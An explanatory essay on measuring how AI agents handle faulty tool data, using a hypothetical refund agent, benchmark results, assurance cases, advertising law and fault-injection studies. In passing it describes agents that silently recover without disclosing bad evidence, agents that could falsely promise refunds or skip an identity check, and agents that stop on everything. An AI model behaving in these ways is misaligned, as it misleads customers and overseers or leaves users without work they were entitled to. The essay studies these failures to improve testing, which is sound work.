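Most agents scored near the maximum for fault robustness on Princeton's public results page, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The 13 agents listed scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and seven of them scored 1.00. Other studies found large losses. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents facing silent tool failures completed 10.9 per cent of workflows, and in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), corrupted tool output caused the largest drop for every model. The results differ mainly because Princeton's faults were mostly explicit and seldom got past the test software's own retries.

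An agent can also have a perfect ratio and still perform poorly. One of the seven agents with a ratio of 1.00 was only 32.1 per cent accurate, with or without faults.

### Two agents with the same ratio

Suppose two refund agents each handle the same 100 requests, first with correct data and then with faults. Each completes 80 correctly without faults and 60 with them, so each has a fault robustness of 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Twenty requests fail harmlessly in both conditions. On the 20 that fail only with faults, agent A stops and explains why, while agent B overpays by €1,237.50 each time.

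| With faults | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault robustness | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Harm severity | No violations to weigh | 0, if the judge rates overpayment as high |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Money lost | None | €24,750 |

The two agents differ in compliance. Under Princeton's constraints, a refund larger than the customer's payment is a violation, while stopping violates none of them. Harm severity indicates how bad B's violations are. If the judge rated them as medium, B's harm severity would be 0.5 and its safety 0.90, but its compliance would still be 0.80.

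The two agents' scores differ only if the judge scores the runs with faults, because without faults both have a compliance of 1.00. The Princeton paper doesn't specify which runs its judge scored, so a buyer who sees a high safety score from this method should ask whether the score covers runs with bad input.

None of these measures shows whether the agent disclosed the problem. If agent A stopped but told its customers the money was coming, its scores could stay the same, because the four τ-bench constraints don't cover false promises. On the outcome scale, though, those 20 runs would move from "stopped and disclosed" to "silent wrong result".

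In *AgentDrift* (2026), Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues replayed real financial dialogues through eight models, once with clean tool data and once with corrupted data. With the corrupted data, the models drifted towards recommendations that were unsafe for the user, but the standard measures of recommendation quality held up and so did not reveal the drift.

### An agent that refuses everything

An agent that hands every request to staff never overpays anyone, so its compliance is 1.00. If the benchmark includes some tasks for which the right outcome is to change nothing, the agent passes those with or without faults, so its fault robustness is also 1.00. Such an agent would be safe but useless, because it leaves all the work to staff.

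An agent that stops on good input is not degrading safely, because the definition requires the loss of function to come from bad input. If the order service returns the correct price and the agent still stops, the stop is what Avižienis and colleagues call a false alarm, a signal that function has been lost when no failure has occurred. Only runs on clean input can reveal false alarms, so a result on garbage input means little without the same agent's result on clean input under the same instructions. Telling the agent to stop whenever anything looks odd may well improve its result on garbage input and worsen its result on clean input.

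Most input is fine, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than genuine ones. Suppose a shop's reviewer did as well as Dip and colleagues' best one, which flagged 82.4 per cent of faulted runs and 13.9 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily refund requests involved bad data, the reviewer would raise about 146 alerts a day, of which about 8 would be genuine. Staff who find nothing wrong in 17 cases out of 18 will probably start approving flagged requests unread, and the agent's stops will then no longer protect anyone. The shop's requirement should therefore include a minimum for ordinary work, such as completing at least 75 of 100 clean requests, as well as its limit on harm.

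### A right answer by luck

A fault may do no harm for reasons unrelated to the agent's care. For example, the customer might take a replacement phone case, so nobody ever uses the figure 1250. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues note that the system may never need the wrong part of its state, that something may overwrite it in time, or that the system may contain a redundancy nobody intended as protection.

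A lucky guess is harder to spot. Suppose an agent receives 1250 as the price of the phone case, assumes that the service now counts in cents, and refunds €12.50 without looking anything up. The amount is right, but an agent that makes the same assumption about a €1,250 laptop would also refund €12.50. On the outcome scale, the phone case looks like a silent recovery. To rule out a guess, a tester can read the trace, the ordered record of what the agent did, and count a recovery only if the agent obtained information that exposed the fault. Alternatively, the tester can run the laptop order as well and check whether the agent leaves the correct price alone.

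Princeton's compliance measure also counts a broken rule as a violation when luck prevents harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so no harm results, but the agent has still broken a rule that would matter with the next caller.

### Whether silent recovery is acceptable

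Agents often recover from bad tool output without saying that anything was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of how agents revise their beliefs, starts from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The experimenters replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a stale, irrelevant or wrong one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of alteration.

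The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5 per cent of the runs that the study judged. In 54.8 per cent, they did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures refer to the same runs, the agents recovered and disclosed the recovery in only about a third of them. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 per cent of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 per cent. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that read well.

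These recovery rates are probably too optimistic for a refund agent. Every run used a question that the agent had already answered correctly once, and every later tool call returned uncorrupted output. The models may also have known some of the answers from training and not needed the remaining evidence, whereas a refund agent has to look up what a customer paid for an order.

Opinions differ on whether the silence matters. On the CRASH scale, an error that the operating system handles before returning control to the program doesn't count as an abort failure, because the program never encounters it. By analogy, a customer doesn't need to hear that a lookup took two attempts, and a stream of such notices would bury the important ones. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* treats silence as a warning sign, because an agent that never challenges bad evidence may pass it on to later steps. Rabanser and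 colleagues also seem to favour disclosure. In their example, a robust research assistant retries a failed search, switches to another search engine, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. But their ratio gives the same credit to an assistant that leaves the note out.

The disagreement shrinks once it is clear who needs to know. A timeout followed by a successful retry leaves nothing to repair. But the decimal point is still missing in the order service, and the next agent to look up an order may not check the payment record. The refund agent also chose to trust one record over another, and staff can reverse that choice only if they know about it. So an agent that pays €12.50 can reasonably tell the customer just that the refund is on its way, but it should report the wrong price to someone who can have it fixed, because otherwise other customers remain exposed to the same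 error.

### A stop that does harm

On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two of its waypoints, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, shared the code DVL. The software picked the wrong one as the point after the flight's exit from British airspace, so it could not work out the British part of the route. It raised a critical error and, according to a report quoted by Computer Weekly, "correctly placed itself into maintenance mode". The backup system also shut itself down, and the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

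The failure was obvious, and no aircraft was in danger, according to NATS. But staff had to process flight plans by hand, and The Stack reports that the rate fell from 800 an hour to about 60. The Independent, citing the official review, reports that 300,000 people had their flights cancelled and another 400,000 were delayed.

The system stopped and reported that it had stopped, which is normally a good outcome, but the stop still did a great deal of harm because so many people depended on the system. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on what the stated bound covers. This stop would be a success if the bound covered only collisions, but a failure if it also limited how long an outage could last.

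Stopping work on only the bad case can avoid much of the harm. Ideally, the NATS system would have set aside the one flight plan and kept processing the rest, although NATS explains that the system could not simply reject the plan. A refund agent can usually put order 4417 on hold and move on to the next customer. Even then, the number of stops matters. If staff can check 50 cases a day, the fifty-first customer waits longer than the shop's limit, and a fault that stops many agents at once could fill the queue within minutes. Testers should count a stop as harmful once the wait exceeds the limit, even if the agent's explanation to the customer is honest.

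## The difference between an assurance and a claim that can be tested

A supplier that advertises that its refund agent "handles bad data gracefully" is giving an assurance. Hardly any test result could contradict it, because the supplier hasn't defined "bad data" or "gracefully". If the agent refunds €1,250 for a €12.50 phone case, the supplier can reply that the price came from the shop's own order service, or that the agent completed the refund without crashing. A testable claim is specific enough for the supplier and the shop to agree in advance which results would disprove it.

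### What a testable claim must state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use, and a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow can invalidate it. For garbage input, these requirements amount to six items, and the right-hand column rewrites the supplier's slogan as a claim that includes all six.

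| The claim must state | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 3.2, meaning a dated version of the model, the harness with its instructions, four tools (order lookup, payment lookup, refund, handover to staff) and permission to refund any amount |
| Class of bad input | The order service returns a well-formed price that is at least ten times too high |
| Operating conditions | The payment record is correct and available, and staff check held cases within a day |
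| Excluded outcome | The agent refunds over €5 more than the customer paid, or tells the customer something false about the refund |
| Rate and confidence | Fewer than 1 in 100 requests with such a price end this way, with 95 per cent confidence |
| End of validity | Any change to release 3.2, to the model behind it or to the format of the order data |

"With 95 per cent confidence" means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This requires about 300 independent trials, and the agent must pass all of them.

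The rate also needs the right denominator. Suppose again that 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests contain bad data, this time a price that is far too high. An agent that overpays on all ten still handles 99 per cent of requests correctly, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the agent fails on every request with a wrong price. Pan and colleagues found a similar effect in reports on self-driving cars that companies tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

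The claim in the table is narrow, but a buyer can see its limits. It doesn't cover a missing payment record or a price that is ten times too low, which could cost the customer €11.25. It also doesn't replace the shop's separate minimum for ordinary work.

### Five premises behind the claim

Suppose the supplier runs 300 trials with wrong prices, and none ends in an excluded outcome. The supplier concludes that the claim holds for the agent the shop will use. That conclusion depends on five premises.

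| Premise | Evidence that would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tested inputs represent those that will occur | A sample of wrong prices from the shop's own order data | Every test price was 100 times too high, but many real errors are tenfold and look more plausible |
| The faults reached the agent | Traces that show the wrong price in a tool result before the agent decided | The harness had stored the correct price from an earlier call and gave the agent that one |
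| The testers judged the outcomes correctly | A comparison of each refund in the payment system with the original charge | The testers read only the closing messages, which are the same whether the agent pays €12.50 or €1,250 |
| There were enough trials | A count of independent trials and the failure rate they can rule out | The 300 trials were ten orders, repeated 30 times each |
| The tested system is the deployed one | Matching version records for every component in the test and in the shop | The supplier tested with a €100 refund limit that the shop later removed |

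Extra evidence for one premise can't make up for missing evidence for another. If the harness always replaced the wrong price with a stored correct one, 10,000 perfect trials would show only how the agent performs on clean input.

The first premise is hard to establish because the shop has no complete record of past errors. It learns of many errors from complaints, and a customer who received €1,250 for a phone case may not complain. A sample from the complaints file would therefore contain too few of the errors that matter most to this claim. Comparing a random sample of order prices with the payment records would be better, though it would take more work and still miss errors that affect both.

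The fifth premise can become false without anyone at the shop or the supplier doing anything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a language model maintained by another company, which may update it without notice. The claim therefore names a dated version of the model. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the supplier can only say that the claim was true of the model on the day of the test.

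### Assurance cases and defeaters

Engineers call a written argument of this kind an assurance case, or a safety case if its main claim is about safety. Lee and colleagues describe a common structure with three parts. The *claim* is a true-or-false statement, the *evidence* is artefacts such as test results, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. In the refund case, the claim is the one in the first table, the evidence includes the 300 trials and their traces, and the five premises are the core of the argument.

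Assurance cases come from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. According to Lee and colleagues, engineers in these fields build a system to a precise specification, analyse its hazards systematically, and can largely rely on the same input producing the same output. After validation, the case stays mostly stable until the next design change. Nobody specifies a language model's behaviour line by line, and developers discover much of what it can do only after training. An assurance case for an agent therefore has to rely more on statistics and be revised more often.

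A *defeater* is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim, such as a wrong assumption, unreliable evidence or a gap in the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that is supposed to fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Wind measurements from the ground could be accurate and still not answer this objection. Each entry in the last column of the table of premises is a defeater for the refund claim.

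A defeater can weaken the case for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the harness had hidden the wrong prices from the agent, the agent might still handle them perfectly, but the trials would not be evidence of that. The supplier could then fix the harness and repeat the trials. The supplier can address other defeaters by narrowing the claim. If the tests used only hundredfold errors, for example, it could limit the claim to those until it has tested tenfold ones.

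Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often poorly. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records how someone found it, which version and component it affects, how serious it is, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should prompt a new review. For the stored prices, the card would name the harness and the release, describe the repeated trials, and require a new check whenever developers change how the harness stores tool results. The card also keeps challenges and rebuttals, since rejected objections can be as informative as accepted ones.

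This kind of record makes it harder for a supplier to raise a few easy objections, answer them, and present the case as thoroughly challenged. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation lets people game audits and project false confidence. So far they have applied their cards to only two case studies and have not tested them with users, so it is unknown whether the cards lead to safer systems. No list of defeaters can be complete, since the most serious one may be something nobody has thought of.

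### What weaker evidence shows

Suppliers often offer evidence that supports none of the five premises directly, though most of it has some use.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "check that prices are plausible", shows how the supplier wants the agent to behave. Its effect depends on the model. ToolMaze's warning about faulty tools, for example, helped Gemini far more than MiniMax-M2.7. The supplier should treat the instruction as part of the system version and test the agent with it in place.

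A benchmark score is a real measurement, but usually of a different system on different inputs. The refund agent has its own harness, tools and permissions, and the benchmark probably contains few orders with a misplaced decimal point, so the first and fifth premises both fail. A shop can reasonably use benchmark scores to choose which models to try first, but Pan and colleagues warn against treating such a measure of capability as evidence of reliability.

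If an agent receives 1250, opens the payment record and refunds €12.50, the demonstration shows that it can catch the error. But an agent that overpays in half of all such cases would pass one demonstration half the time, and three in a row one time in eight. The supplier also chooses the example and may have rehearsed it. A failed demonstration is more informative, because a single overpayment refutes a claim that the agent never overpays.

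Certificates mostly concern the supplier's organization. SOC 2 is an audit report on a company's controls over matters such as security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. Neither shows how often this agent pays a wrong amount. A good audit of how the supplier approves and records changes could still support the fifth premise, because it would make an unrecorded change to the agent less likely.

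The agent's own account of what it would do is the weakest of these. An agent asked what it does when a price looks wrong will probably answer that it checks the payment record. But it learns from the question that the price looks wrong, while in a real run it sees only the number 1250. An explanation given after a run has a similar weakness. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that a model's explanation may be incomplete or may not reflect the process that produced its output, and that people may accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence. Dykstra adds that AI systems write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. The shop can use the agent's account to decide what to test, but the payment records are better evidence of what the agent did.

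### What suppliers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. By contrast, nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

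Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, which is a developer's report on an AI system's risks and test results. A system card may contain little about garbage input. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not list any test of how it handles faulty data from a tool.

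Companies disclosed the least about products for businesses, the kind a shop would be most likely to buy. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66 per cent of the safety entries on these products, against 44 per cent for chat-based agents. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is typical. The company lists certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it has not published the test's method or results.

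The index covers only public information, so these figures don't show that suppliers fail to test their agents. A supplier may give customers results that it doesn't publish. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. More recent evidence doesn't suggest much improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their large general-purpose models in 2025, after improving the year before, and that they rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks for their most advanced models.

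When a business sets up an agent on someone else's platform, no single company can supply all the evidence. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product, because the platform's owner can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the underlying model. If the shop writes its own refund rules and connects its own order service, the platform's tests can't establish the fifth premise. The shop will have to run some trials on its own configuration, or pay someone to run them.

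### Performance claims in US law

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. According to FTC training slides, this rule covers express claims, implied claims and whatever else an advertisement conveys to reasonable consumers. Vague wording therefore doesn't necessarily protect a supplier. If reasonable buyers take "handles bad data gracefully" to mean that the agent won't pay out on an obviously wrong price, the supplier may need evidence for that.

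The Workado case shows how a testable claim can fail. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text, which is little better than a coin toss if half the texts come from an AI. The complaint also alleged that the model behind the tool worked effectively only on academic writing. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising such a tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. There is no settled standard yet for what counts as such evidence for an AI product. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects it to include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

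Pieces Technologies sells software that writes summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The parties filed their settlement in late August 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). It included no financial penalty, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its stated rate was accurate.

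The two advertised figures are the same number written in two ways, so they mean different things only if "critical" and "severe" do. The number of errors they allow also depends on the unit being counted. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Across that many summaries, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow about 54 severe errors if it applied to summaries, or about 1,080 if it applied to sentences and each summary had 20.

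Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose what such a metric means and how it calculated the figure, or else hire an independent auditor. The agreement runs for five years, though HIPAA Journal quotes the company as saying that the state can end it after one. Even if the industry has no agreed way to classify such errors, as Pieces argued, a company can publish its own definition along with its rate so that others can judge whether the definition is reasonable.

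### European law and testing standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". This covers faults in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A wrong price from an order service seems to qualify. Developers may meet the requirement partly through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

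Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

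The article also sets no failure rate and names no class of faults. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its key terms, including robustness. Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require an accuracy figure for bad input. Guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, lists documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions among the ways to demonstrate compliance. Such evidence is closer to a testable claim, but the supplier decides which conditions to test.

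Technical standards should fill in some of this detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but the work has fallen behind schedule, and the 2026 regulation gives the delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published a general framework for managing AI risk and, in 2026, a draft evaluation method called TEVV-Athlon. Pan and colleagues summarize the draft's four stages as stating objectives, building evaluations for the specific context, applying the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. The last stage is the natural place to look for defeaters. But Pan and colleagues stress that such frameworks only guide the work, and that a reliability claim still needs measured results from the system itself.

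### Whether the effort is worth it

Small suppliers may object that they can't afford all this. A supplier that changes its agent every month would have to revise its assurance case just as often, and an employee short of time might update the document without repeating the tests. The document would then not show how the current agent behaves, and it could be worse than having none if its length impressed buyers who never checked the evidence. Gohar and colleagues' findings about poorly documented defeaters suggest this worry is realistic even in industries with long experience of assurance cases.

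The usual reply is to scale the evidence to the possible harm. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* applies this approach to the AI Act, proposing criteria for matching controls, including robustness controls, to the level of risk. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend starting with tasks in which a person confirms each result, and writing a reliability case before giving the system more autonomy. If the refund agent only drafts refunds for staff to approve, a one-page claim and a few dozen trials may be enough, as long as staff read the drafts. If it can pay any amount without approval, the shop should ask for evidence on all five premises.

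Much of the benefit comes from writing down the six items and the five premises, which takes perhaps an afternoon and may reveal that nobody has checked whether the wrong prices reached the agent. The trials take more work, but once the supplier has automated them, repeating them after each change takes mostly computing time.

Scaling the evidence to the harm works only if the shop estimates the harm correctly. The cost of one bad refund is a poor guide, because a lost decimal point affects every order until someone fixes it. If the agent made 40 phone-case refunds before anyone noticed, the shop would lose €49,500. If the payment system rejected any refund above €50, those refunds would fail, and 40 smaller errors would lose the shop less than €2,000. The shop could then reasonably accept weaker evidence about the agent, but it would need evidence that the limit works.

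## Producing the tests: fault injection and fuzzing

Many faults are too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for them. An order service might run for a year before it drops a decimal point, and the shop would then lose money finding out how its agent reacts. *Fault injection* means deliberately introducing a known fault at a chosen point and recording what the system does. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that this lets testers control and repeat the conditions. Fault injection covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so testers also use *fuzzing*, in which software generates large numbers of odd inputs.

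### How to inject a fault

1. Choose the injection point. The tester can alter what the model returns to the harness, what a tool returns to the agent, or the environment state, such as a price in the order database.
2. Choose the fault and its persistence, for example a transient timeout or a permanently lost decimal point.
3. Fix the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which software generates its "random" choices, and reset every database before each run.
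4. Run each task in three versions: a clean run without the injection software, a *null injection* in which the software is in place but alters nothing, and a run with the fault.
5. Confirm *exposure*, which means that the fault actually reached the agent in that run.
6. Set the same limits on time and retries for all three versions, and count a run that hits a limit as failed.
7. Compare the versions of each task with one another, and only then average the differences.

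The injection point affects how realistic the fault is. If the tester changes 12.50 to 1250 only in the order lookup's response, and the agent has another tool that lists the customer's past orders, that tool will still show 12.50. This gives the agent a clue that a real database error would not. Changing the database record avoids this problem. A fault at the model interface tests the harness, because the harness receives the garbage when the model's reply breaks off halfway through a refund request.

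Fixed seeds make the injector repeatable, but not the agent, so each test still needs several runs. The null injection shows whether the test software disturbs the agent, perhaps by slowing or reformatting the responses. If the clean and null versions score differently, the tester can't attribute the whole drop in score to the fault.

It is easy to forget to check that the agent encountered the injected fault. A fault in an order lookup, for example, has no effect if the agent never looks up the order. The *Chaos Testing* documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that a score of 0.5 may mean that the agent barely passed or that no fault occurred. The tester can log each injection separately or mark it in the trace, as the software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does. The agent must not see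 the mark, and ideally whoever judges the run should not see it either. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from traces, removes such labels and keeps the answers in a separate file.

The tester should write down the acceptable outcomes before the first run. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends documenting acceptance criteria for each scenario and injecting faults at least once a month.

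### A test plan for the refund agent

For order 4417, the €12.50 phone case, a small plan might look like this.

| Test | Injection point | What goes wrong | Persistence | Sign of exposure | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Nothing | None | None needed | Refunds €12.50 |
| Null injection | Order lookup | Nothing, but the response passes through the injector | None | The injector's log lists the lookup | Refunds €12.50 |
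| Lost decimal point | Order database | 12.50 becomes 1250 | Permanent | The trace shows 1250 before the agent decides | Refunds €12.50, or holds the case and says so |
| Timeout | Order lookup | The first call gets no answer | Transient | The trace shows the timeout | Retries and refunds €12.50 |
| False success | Refund tool | The tool returns "refunded" but moves no money | Transient | The trace shows "refunded" and the payment system shows no transfer | Finds the gap, then pays once or alerts staff |
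| Broken reply | Model interface | The refund request stops after "12" | Transient | The harness's log holds the incomplete request | The harness rejects the request and asks the model again |

The plan should use many orders, including a laptop that really costs €1,250, to catch false alarms.

Suppose the supplier runs the null and lost-decimal versions on 100 orders. On 70 orders both versions end acceptably, on 20 only the null version does, on 4 only the faulted version does, and on 6 neither does. The share of acceptable outcomes falls from 90 to 74 per cent. Comparing the versions order by order also reveals the 4 orders that went better with the fault, which two separate averages would hide. These 4 show that the agent varies from run to run, so some of the 20 losses are probably due to chance too.

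### MCP-Injector

Iannillo and colleagues followed most of these steps in their October 2026 study of tool faults. To decide which faults to inject, they first collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o sorted these by type of failure and persistence, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand, with high agreement.

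About three quarters of the threads described no failure. The rest yielded 13,824 reports in which both the type and the persistence were clear.

| Fault | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| Well-formed but wrong output | 1,889 | 13.7% |
| No response at all | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| Output of the wrong type | 559 | 4.0% |
| Long delay | 209 | 1.5% |
| Small mistake in the output | 192 | 1.4% |

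Of these faults, 91.3 per cent were permanent, 8.0 per cent intermittent and 0.75 per cent transient.

The table counts GitHub reports, which over-represent persistent problems that developers can reproduce, because a brief glitch is often gone before anyone writes it up. Silent faults are probably under-represented, since someone has to notice a fault before reporting it. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mixture a stress profile and don't treat it as an estimate of how often tools fail. A team with its own incident records should use those instead.

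MCP-Injector is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It acts as the tool server for the agent and as the agent for the server, so neither the agent nor the tools need any changes. For each call, it reads the request, decides whether to inject a fault, forwards or blocks the call, alters the response if necessary, and logs what it did.

The experiment ran every combination of 25 tasks, three seeds, two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B), three harnesses and three conditions (no proxy, null injection and faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. Each run could last up to 3,000 seconds. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

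The null injection made no statistically significant difference to the scores. Injecting faults cut the average task-completion score by 60 per cent, from 8.08 to 3.23. Most agents still finished and gave an answer, but the score fell by 57 per cent even on tasks they finished in both conditions.

According to the log, the planned fault never reached the agent in 55 of the 450 faulted runs, in 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Without those 55 runs, the score drops by 67 per cent. A careful report gives both this figure and the one for all 450 runs, because neither is simply the right one. Agents choose whether to call a tool, so the runs in which a fault reached the agent are not a random sample.

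Permanent wrong output made up 12.5 per cent of the planned mix of faults but 28.9 per cent of the faults the proxy delivered. Agents that received plausible wrong data kept calling tools and received more of it, while agents that received error messages made fewer calls.

The three harnesses reacted differently to faults. The planning loop from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, switched to another tool 68 per cent of the time after a fault, because its planner draws up a new list of tools in every round. Agents on LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK more often stopped calling tools and answered with what they had. LangChain lost the fewest points. The MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 1.86), and the OpenAI harness lost 0.84 more (−0.08 to 1.77). The evidence that the harness matters is only suggestive, because the first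 interval nearly reaches zero, the second includes it, and the MCP-Bench loop received 8.6 faults per run against LangChain's 2.3.

Iannillo and colleagues found no case, in the reasoning they examined, of an agent working out that a fault was permanent. Agents tended to assume they had used the wrong parameters, and one called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. A harness can limit such retries more reliably than a model can.

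### ReliabilityBench and AgentChaos

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Across 1,280 runs, it repeated tasks and varied the wording of requests and the rate of tool faults. Software judged each run by the final state of the database, so an agent could not pass by falsely claiming success.

Rewording the requests and adding distractions lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent. Injecting faults lowered reliability by 7.5 per cent for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and by 10.0 per cent for one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52.

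Gupta also reports that rate limits, in which a service refuses calls because it has had too many, did more damage than other faults. The evidence for that ranking is weak because each fault type had only 80 runs, so the 2.5-point gap between rate limits and the mixed faults amounts to two runs.

AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, intercepts the web traffic between the harness and the model's provider and injects faults into it, so it works without changes to the agent's code. Its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault settings, such as server errors, empty replies and replies cut to 30 per cent of their length. Some faults occur once, some on every call, and some in bursts.

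The losses ranged widely. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, MapCoder, a coding system whose stages each pass their work to the next, lost 48.6 percentage points on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Three other multi-agent systems lost between 18 and 24 points. Mini-SE, a single agent with tools, lost 0.87 points on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cut-off replies did the most harm because they looked like valid output, while the systems detected crashes and retried the calls. When every model call failed, systems lost up to 62 points.

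### Why the studies disagree

These losses are hard to reconcile with the Princeton study, in which most models scored near the maximum for fault robustness. The table shows how the experiments differed.

| | Iannillo and colleagues | Gupta | AgentChaos | Rabanser and colleagues (Princeton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection point | Tool results | Tool results | Model replies | Tool and API calls |
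| Main faults | Explicit errors, some wrong data | Even mix of errors and altered data | Errors, cut-off or corrupted text | Nine in ten explicit |
| Persistence | Nearly all permanent | Mostly single calls | From one call to every call | Single calls |
| How often | 88% of faulted runs met a fault | About 17.5% of calls | Varies by setting | 20% of calls, about 2% after retries |
| Models | Two open-weight models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Four, including GPT-5.2 | 15 from three companies |
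| Scoring | Model judge, 0 to 10 | Final database state | Tests passed or answers correct | Final database state or exact answer |
| Loss | 60% | 7.5 to 10% | 0.9 to 49 points | Small for most models |

Exposure probably explains most of the gap. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, a faulted call doesn't go straight to the agent. The test software first retries it up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success. The share of calls that deliver a fault is therefore

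0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2 per cent. If an agent makes ten calls per task, roughly four runs in five contain no fault at all. Even an agent that failed whenever it met a fault would keep about 81 per cent of its accuracy. The paper describes these retries as the agent's own, but if the software follows the pseudocode, the high scores are partly a credit to the wrapper.

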